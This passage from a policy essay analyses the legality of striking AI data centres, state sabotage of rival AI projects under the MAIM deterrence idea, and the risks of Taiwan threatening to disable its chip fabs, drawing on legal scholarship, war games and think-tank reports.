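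Nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's data centres in the UAE or Bahrain were doing military work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud behind Gulf banking was also processing targeting data, because American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on Amazon's infrastructure. But Amazon has data centres all over the world, so this doesn't show that the work was done in the Gulf. Just Security notes that American rules normally keep defence data in the United States or on military premises. It adds that armies prefer to run time-sensitive AI close to the fighting, to avoid delays in sending data, so military use of the Gulf sites is conceivable.

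Lawyers draw different conclusions from this thin record. Just Security says nobody can reach a definitive judgement yet. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but say there is too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes that reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. There is arguably too little information to judge the strikes on the Gulf sites either. Moffet and Travers's case against Iran is strongest if Iran had no evidence beyond what is public, because an attacker needs sufficient grounds before it strikes.

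They also disagree about shared buildings. A legal scholar told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, the whole building can become a military objective once the facility makes an effective contribution to military action. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also accept that a commercial data centre may qualify in some circumstances. Moffet and Travers think that attacking a shared centre may be indiscriminate, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that data centres should not be considered lawful targets. Its position has little support as a description of current law, but governments could adopt it in a new treaty.

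### How to count lost services

Under the rule of proportionality, attacking even a lawful target may be prohibited if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments disagree about which losses to include in this comparison. Just Security describes one view that the United States and Israel share and another that the ICRC favours.

| Expected civilian loss | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
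|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the targeted building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| People inside or nearby, and neighbouring buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses a vital service | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
| Civilian data | Probably doesn't count | Depends on whether data is an "object" |
| Customers who can't use a banking app | Doesn't count as mere inconvenience | Doesn't count as mere inconvenience |

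The dispute over data matters because a fire can erase records worth far more than the servers. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* explains that the main targeting rules may not protect civilian data if data doesn't count as an object. Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker must count the loss of a service as harm when it involves no physical damage or injury.

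Moffet and Travers would take more into account than the American view does. They point out that a data centre may run transport, electricity and desalination, and suggest that disabling one could breach Article 54's protection for things that civilians need to survive. That is plausible for a centre that controls a city's drinking water, though the attacker's purpose would have to be to deny people that water.

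Backups reduce both the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from destroying a data centre. If a hospital's records are safe in another country, losing one centre does less harm to civilians. Destroying the centre also brings less military advantage when the army's data is safe elsewhere, which makes any civilian deaths harder to justify.

An attacker often can't know which services a data centre hosts, and the law requires it to consider only harm it can foresee. Hickey and colleagues therefore advise companies to publicise the civilian uses of their sites. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, the online equivalent of a red cross, to mark the systems of hospitals and aid organisations. The emblem wouldn't stop an attack on a shared building, but the attacker could no longer say it didn't know that a hospital was using the building.

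Governments that use commercial data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. Moffet and Travers think this requires physically separating military from civilian computing. Just Security treats separation as one option, alongside keeping military work out of centres that run critical civilian services. Hickey and colleagues say full separation isn't currently feasible for many companies, because their military customers buy the same products as everyone else.

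Attacking a nuclear plant that powers a large AI data centre could raise a further problem. Article 56 of the protocol forbids attacks on nuclear plants if they could release radiation and kill many civilians. A plant loses this protection only if it provides regular, significant and direct power for military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. An attacker who could bomb the data centre or cut the power line between the two would rarely meet that test.

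### Sabotage in peacetime

MAIM mostly concerns sabotage in peacetime. The law of war wouldn't yet apply, so a state couldn't justify bombing a rival's data centre by calling it a military objective. It would need a claim of self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack or an imminent one, so the United States couldn't use force in self-defence against it. By the same reasoning, China couldn't use force in self-defence against American projects. Research that might produce a weapon in a few years doesn't fit the usual meaning of imminent. Supporters of MAIM might reply that waiting for an actual attack would be fatal if superintelligence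 left the victim unable to respond, but that is an argument for changing the law.

Corn and Jensen think milder sabotage can be lawful. They doubt that data poisoning (corrupting the data a rival uses to train its AI) would amount to force, and they know of no international rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. The Stuxnet attack on Iran is closer to being a use of force. Many lawyers call it one, but no state has officially done so. The National (2026) describes state cyberattacks as a legal grey area for this reason.

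A separate rule, as the International Court of Justice defines it, forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether sabotage breaks this rule depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. An operation meant to dictate what the other state does may be unlawful, whereas a carefully limited one that only slows the work may not be.

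Secret sabotage that spoils a training run might be lawful under their test. But MAIM is supposed to deter, so a government has to let its rival know that sabotage will continue until the project stops. That looks much more like dictating the rival's choices, which makes a more effective threat harder to defend under the rule against intervention.

Other lawyers would object even to the quiet version. France and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty without being forceful or coercive, while Britain has said that no such separate rule exists. Corn and Jensen's analysis is more permissive than the French and Dutch positions. A treaty could settle the matter for its members by getting their consent in advance, as MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence tries to do, but it couldn't bind a country that refused to join.

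### When making the threat is unlawful

A threat can be unlawful even if nobody carries it out. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 advisory opinion that if using force in a given case would be illegal, "the threat to use such force will likewise be illegal". The opinion is not binding, but no state that appeared before the court argued that such a threat would be lawful.

A threat by Taiwan to disable its own fabs would easily pass this test. Article 2(4) covers force in a state's international relations, and disabling a factory on Taiwan's own territory isn't force against China, however much it harms the Chinese economy. The court declined to consider the use of nuclear weapons within a state's own borders because no state had raised the subject.

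McKinney and Harris's other suggestion, that Taiwan threaten to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, is much riskier. The strikes would have to be a necessary and proportionate response to the invasion, and each factory would have to be a military objective. Attacking civilian factories to punish China would not meet the last condition.

Bombing the fabs without Taipei's consent would be unlawful on every view of Taiwan's status, so an American threat to do it would be unlawful too. So far the United States has not officially made such a threat. O'Brien, Seth Moulton and Colby were speaking for themselves in their known remarks. If a serving official repeated Colby's posts as government policy, lawyers could no longer dismiss them as private opinion.

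Iran's threat against the Stargate site came from a military spokesman, so it was official. He didn't claim that the site was doing military work. Unless Iran could show that it was, the threatened attack would have been unlawful, and so was the threat.

The court also gave examples of illegal threats, such as threatening force to make a state follow or not follow "certain political or economic paths". A government that threatened air strikes unless a rival stopped developing superintelligence would come very close to that description. It could avoid the rule by threatening only sabotage that falls short of force, but it would have to give up the most alarming steps on MAIM's escalation ladder.

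## How the threat could start or widen a war

Even a lawful plan to disable the fabs could make a war more likely or draw more countries into one. McKinney and Harris think their version is much less dangerous than threatening a war between China and the United States. Whether they are right depends partly on how Beijing, Taipei and Washington would behave once the plan existed.

### Attacking before the threat is ready

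Suppose Taiwan announced that its fabs would have a working self-destruct mechanism within a year. China would then have a reason to invade before the mechanism was ready, because it could no longer put off an invasion indefinitely without losing the chance to capture the fabs. In the earlier example where the fabs may well survive a war, invading was worth 7.2 to China without the threat and −3.9 with it. Dale Copeland's theory about leaders who expect to lose access, which Pham and Scholten discuss, supports the same conclusion.

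To avoid giving Beijing a deadline for invading, Taiwan could wait to announce the mechanism until it was finished, but a project involving TSMC's staff would be hard to keep secret. The remote shutdown of ASML's machines would create no deadline if it already works. A deadline would also matter only if Beijing badly wanted the fabs. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* quotes an American intelligence assessment that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They seem to be in no hurry, but without a fixed date they could also decide to invade sooner.

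### Seizing the fabs first

Once a war began, the threat would make the fabs early targets, along with the people and communications that control them. China might send troops to seize the fabs ahead of the main landing, as Japan did with its paratroops at Palembang, or try to capture whoever could give the order to disable them. If Taiwan expected this, it would plan to disable the fabs within minutes. If China expected that, it would try to attack with even less warning.

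Taiwan could authorise local commanders to disable chip factories without orders. China would then gain less by killing or capturing the leaders in Taipei, but a frightened officer would be more likely to wreck a factory by mistake.

China would probably aim for surprise whatever Taiwan planned. McKinney and Harris quote a 2013 Chinese military text that urges commanders to catch the enemy unexpectedly. Raiding and guarding the fabs would also use troops that China needed elsewhere, for example to seize a port. The threat might therefore affect which targets China attacked first more than how much warning Taiwan got.

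### Quarantine, blockade and landing

Only an invasion would trigger McKinney and Harris's automatic mechanism, but China could put pressure on Taiwan without invading. It could impose a quarantine, in which Chinese ships and aircraft would inspect cargo and turn some of it away while letting most trade continue, or a blockade, which would stop most or all trade.

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND tabletop exercise about such a crisis. China demands unification in 2025, imposes a quarantine and forbids Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States. In one version, Taiwan refuses to unify but doesn't try to break the quarantine by force. It stops exporting high-end chips to everyone, hoping to appease Beijing without singling out Washington. China then cuts off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports, and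 the fabs stop. Taipei threatens to destroy the fabs only if China attempts a full-scale invasion.

Waiting for a landing is sensible, because destroying the fabs any earlier would cost Taiwan a great deal and deny China very little.

| Event | Likely state of the fabs | Reason to wait | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Running | No Chinese troops are near them | Keep producing |
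| Blockade | Idle once fuel runs short | Other countries want the blockade lifted so that the fabs can restart | Protect the machines |
| Capture of an outlying island | Running | The main island may never be attacked | Prepare a shutdown |
| Landing on the main island | Running or idle | The landing may fail | Shut down in a way the owners can reverse |
| Troops close to a fab | Stopped | Defenders may still hold them off | Decide whether to destroy it |

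Taiwan would find it hard to decide whether losing an outlying island should trigger the destruction. Nine retired generals from Taiwan, Japan and the United States took part in a simulated invasion in June 2025. A source told the Taipei Times that the exercise suggested China could capture the outlying islands first and then make a surprise attack on Taiwan from the east. Taiwan would sacrifice its main industry for very little if it acted when a small island fell, but waiting might leave it too little time to act once the surprise attack began.

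Tying the threat to a landing also leaves China able to get the fabs through coercion. In the other version of RAND's script, Taiwan agrees to unify after a year of debate under the quarantine. Chinese troops occupy the island, and officials take control of TSMC without interrupting production, although many skilled workers flee. The threat might therefore lead China to choose slow coercion over invasion. That could still be an improvement, because it leaves more time to negotiate. In some of the blockade games in CSIS's *Lights Out?*, players found a way to limit the violence. Taiwan could hardly extend the threat to cover a negotiated surrender, because the government that signed the agreement would also have to order the fabs destroyed.

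### False alarms and cyberattacks

Some apparent signs of an invasion could have another cause. *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a game that began with three TSMC plants halting production for two months during a political crisis. Engineers found corrupted code but couldn't tell whether a software fault or a cyberattack was the cause.

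Someone monitoring the fabs from abroad might be equally unsure what had happened if the machines stopped sending data. China might have cut the cables before landing, or a network might have failed. If lost contact counted as an invasion, a software fault could trigger the destruction of TSMC. Even a small yearly risk of this adds up over decades.

Wrecking the fabs by mistake could also start a war. Beijing might think that Taiwan had done it because it was about to declare independence and expected to be attacked. China would have lost the chip supply that gave it a reason not to attack.

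Taiwan could require a human decision before disabling its fabs, along with evidence that a hacker couldn't easily fake, such as sightings of Chinese troops by observers in several places. But gathering this evidence would take time, which would help China if it was trying to seize the fabs quickly. Taiwan could order a reversible shutdown on weaker evidence.

### Missiles against mainland fabs

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to make and publicise plans to hit chip factories on the mainland, such as SMIC's plant in Shanghai, with cruise and ballistic missiles. They reasoned that China would suffer more from losing TSMC if it lost its own fabs too. That argument is stronger now than in 2021, because SMIC has since learned to make chips that can partly replace TSMC's.

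China would have strong reason to destroy Taiwan's missile launchers at the start of a war, or earlier if it thought Taiwan was about to fire. China might not know an incoming missile's target until the missile landed. A miss could kill people in a city of about 25 million, and the Chinese public would probably demand retaliation against Taiwanese cities. If the missiles were American, or relied on American targeting data, China could hold the United States responsible.

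Even if China were already invading, Taiwan could lose more by attacking Shanghai. An invader that wants to govern Taiwan has reasons to spare its cities, and such an attack would weaken those reasons. The National Interest adds that attacking civilian factories could lose Taiwan international sympathy, and asks whether Taiwan would also have to destroy TSMC's own plants in China. One of these is in Nanjing, according to Kumar. Disabling the fabs in Taiwan carries none of these risks, so Taiwan could threaten to do that without also threatening missile strikes.

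### An American role

McKinney and Harris make it a condition that the United States do nothing China's leaders would see as an act of war. They warn that Beijing might attack American forces first if it considered the United States an active participant. Beijing's view of American actions would therefore matter more than any legal definition.

Flying engineers out on civilian aircraft would probably not bring the United States into the war, but passing on a shutdown command through an American satellite network might. American troops guarding the fabs, an option that Kumar says Washington has considered, would stand directly in the way of Chinese soldiers. Bombing the fabs, which Elbridge Colby has been willing to contemplate, would most clearly bring the United States into the war.

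Beijing could also blame the United States if Taiwan destroyed its own fabs. Chinese propagandists have claimed since 2021 that the Americans would blow up TSMC. If the fabs exploded on the first day of a war, some Chinese commanders might believe that American missiles were responsible, and China might respond by attacking American bases in Japan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. According to The Straits Times, Japanese law would permit the government to use its armed forces in such a situation.

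McKinney and Harris hoped their approach would let the United States give up vulnerable bases in Japan, because they might tempt China to strike first. As long as the bases remain, Taiwan and Washington could reduce the danger by making clear beforehand that only Taiwan would disable the fabs. But the more Washington distances itself from the threat, the less it can do to make the threat believable.

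An American attack on Taiwan's chip factories would widen the war only if the United States had otherwise meant to stay out. If Chinese and American forces were already fighting, Beijing would have more serious concerns than the bombing of a factory in Taiwan.

### After the fabs are gone

Once a threat has been carried out, it no longer gives the opponent a reason to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the conquest of Taiwan is worth 20 more to China than halting, while keeping Taiwan's chip supply is worth 30. If the fabs still work and China believes that halting would save them, halting leaves it 10 better off than continuing. Once the fabs are destroyed, continuing leaves it 20 better off, because halting no longer brings the chips back.

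A reversible shutdown would avoid part of this problem, because Taiwan could offer to restart the machines if Chinese troops withdrew. Taiwan could also destroy one fab as a warning and spare the others. But the remaining fabs would then be even more tempting to seize, and China might doubt that Taiwan would destroy them too.

China might also fight less carefully around a chip plant that was already ruined. If Donald Trump was right that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan for fear of losing the plants, people living nearby would lose some protection once the plants were ruined. The effect may be small, because China would still have to govern and rebuild whatever it damaged.

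Other countries might lose a reason to help Taiwan if its chip factories were destroyed. In January 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called a blockade of the island or the destruction of its chip industry "an economic apocalypse". That danger gives the US a powerful reason to prevent a war, but sending forces after the factories were gone couldn't quickly restore the supply of chips.

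The United States would have other reasons to act. *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* (Templeman, 2026) groups the reasons that American governments have given since 1950 under geography, symbolism, economic interests and political interests. Destroying the fabs would mainly affect the economic reasons. Taiwan would still lie between Japan and the Philippines, both of which have defence treaties with the United States.

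Destroying the fabs would also remove a reason to abandon Taiwan. In RAND's exercise, one of Washington's options was to stop supporting Taiwan's resistance so that the fabs could restart under Chinese control. Martin and colleagues think that moving production out of Taiwan would make the United States and its allies more willing to help the island, because a war would then disrupt their economies less. People who believe in the silicon shield expect it to make them less willing. Neither side has direct evidence, and different governments might react differently.

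### Compared with threatening a great-power war

McKinney and Harris repeated in Taiwan News that losing the fabs would harm the Taiwanese less than a great-power war. They are probably right, but a threat with milder consequences can still be more dangerous if it makes an invasion more likely.

Suppose a great-power war would do 1,000 units of harm, and an invasion in which Taiwan destroyed its fabs and the United States stayed out would do 300. If the American threat to fight leaves a 5% chance of war, the expected harm is 50 units. Relying on McKinney and Harris's penalties instead would lower the expected harm only if the chance of an invasion were below about 17% (50/300). If there is a 30% chance that the United States would fight anyway, the expected harm from an invasion rises to 510 units (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 300), and the chance of an invasion would have to be below about 10% (50/510).

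Two critics of McKinney and Harris's proposal expect its penalties to have little effect. In a War College podcast about the proposal, Roger Cliff, a specialist on China's military, summarised a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who thought losing the chip industry would be minor compared with the other economic damage of a war. Cliff mostly agreed, pointing out that China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan and would probably lose that trade. Both also said that the reassurances McKinney and Harris want Washington to offer Beijing are already American policy. If so, the reassurances, which are meant to make China more willing to wait, add little.

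Cliff nevertheless thought that anything that made an invasion worse for China would help to deter one. He wanted the United States to keep enough military power to defeat an invasion, and rejected McKinney and Harris's view that China could already conquer Taiwan. He also rejected Chan's alternative of threatening to destroy China's military. He said that threatening the Chinese regime's survival would be "hugely escalatory" and could cause the all-out war that everyone wanted to avoid.

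Adding the threat against the fabs to a strong military defence is probably safer than relying on the threat alone. But the risk of a war between China and the United States would then remain, so this version would lose the main advantage that McKinney and Harris claim for their plan.

### Goldstein's warning

Lyle Goldstein directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, published on 10 November, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's new American plants but fears they could help draw the United States into a war. He thinks the investment may come to look like a large bribe meant to force Washington to defend Taiwan. He argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan "cannot constitute a rationale for US military intervention". China has nuclear weapons and cares intensely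 about Taiwan, while the interests at stake are secondary for most Americans.

The American plants should eventually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, as Goldstein accepts in theory. Until then, TSMC's Arizona fabs will depend on Taiwan, so his worry is reasonable for the next few years. His strongest point is that a nuclear war would harm Americans far more than any chip shortage would.

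Chips are only one reason for defending Taiwan. In *Target Taiwan*, Goldstein (2025) also disputes the military case, arguing that conquering the island would do little to help China expand further and that an attack would probably bring American allies closer to the United States. Readers who reject those claims could accept his warning about chips and still favour defending Taiwan.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* takes a more favourable view of American dependence on Taiwan. It recommends using the AI industry's reliance on the island to argue for stability, both to Americans and to Beijing. It doesn't call for fighting over the chip factories, but a president who had spent years calling the chips vital might find it harder to stay out of a war.

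Goldstein's warning is a strong objection to an American plan to bomb the fabs, since that plan would involve the United States in a war because of the chips. It is a much weaker objection to a Taiwanese plan, because Taiwan could disable its fabs without American soldiers.

### What the war games tested

No published exercise appears to have tested whether the threat would deter China. RAND's exercise comes closest, because Taipei makes the threat in the script, but no team played China. The three teams of players came from the US executive and legislative branches and industries that use chips, and RAND's staff supplied the actions of China, Taiwan and everyone else. The organisers also excluded war as an option.

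The exercise revealed more about how Americans might react to losing the chips. Many officials were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and first asked for more analysis. When Taiwan unified peacefully with China in the exercise, the industry players wanted to keep doing business with TSMC, while the officials wanted restrictions. When the fabs stopped, everyone wanted the government to ration chips. Some players suggested stockpiling or recycling them. Martin and colleagues consider both ideas impractical because companies design high-end chips for particular products. They concluded that Washington had only bad choices: accept China's demands, endure years of lower output or go to war. They mention that equipment makers might be able to disable a fab's machines remotely, but only as a subject for future study.

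The CNAS game did have a China team, along with American and Taiwanese teams. Thirty participants from government, industry and civil society played online in April 2021. They took four turns, each representing a year, ending in 2029. CNAS designed the game to study pressure short of war and ran it only once, so it can't show how players would react to the threat of an invasion.

The China team relied mostly on economic pressure. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reports that the team restricted Taiwan's farm exports and tourism and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It sometimes used military force as a distraction. The American and Taiwanese teams couldn't agree on building advanced fabs outside Taiwan, and their relations suffered.

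Taiwan's team also resisted when the Americans tried to evacuate chip engineers to the United States, because it feared a brain drain, according to CNAS (2022). McKinney and Harris's package includes a similar evacuation, so Taipei might object to that part too. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) criticised the CNAS report for overemphasising chips.

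Other exercises looked at different parts of a crisis. CSIS modelled which ships would reach a blockaded Taiwan over 20 weeks and how much energy the island could produce. Domino Theory covered a Taiwanese exercise, set in 2030, that examined how markets, foreign workers and industries would respond to pressure short of an invasion. In November 2025, CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, tested European decision-making as a simulated Taiwan crisis escalated. Governments may also have tested the threat in the war games that Kumar mentions.

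A direct test would need a war game in which the China team could invade, blockade or do nothing. The organisers could run the same crisis many times, with Taiwan making a believable threat against its own fabs in half the games. They could then compare how often the China team invaded, how early it attacked and whether it targeted the fabs first. Players don't face the consequences that real leaders would, but the test could at least show whether the threat makes people more cautious or more hurried.
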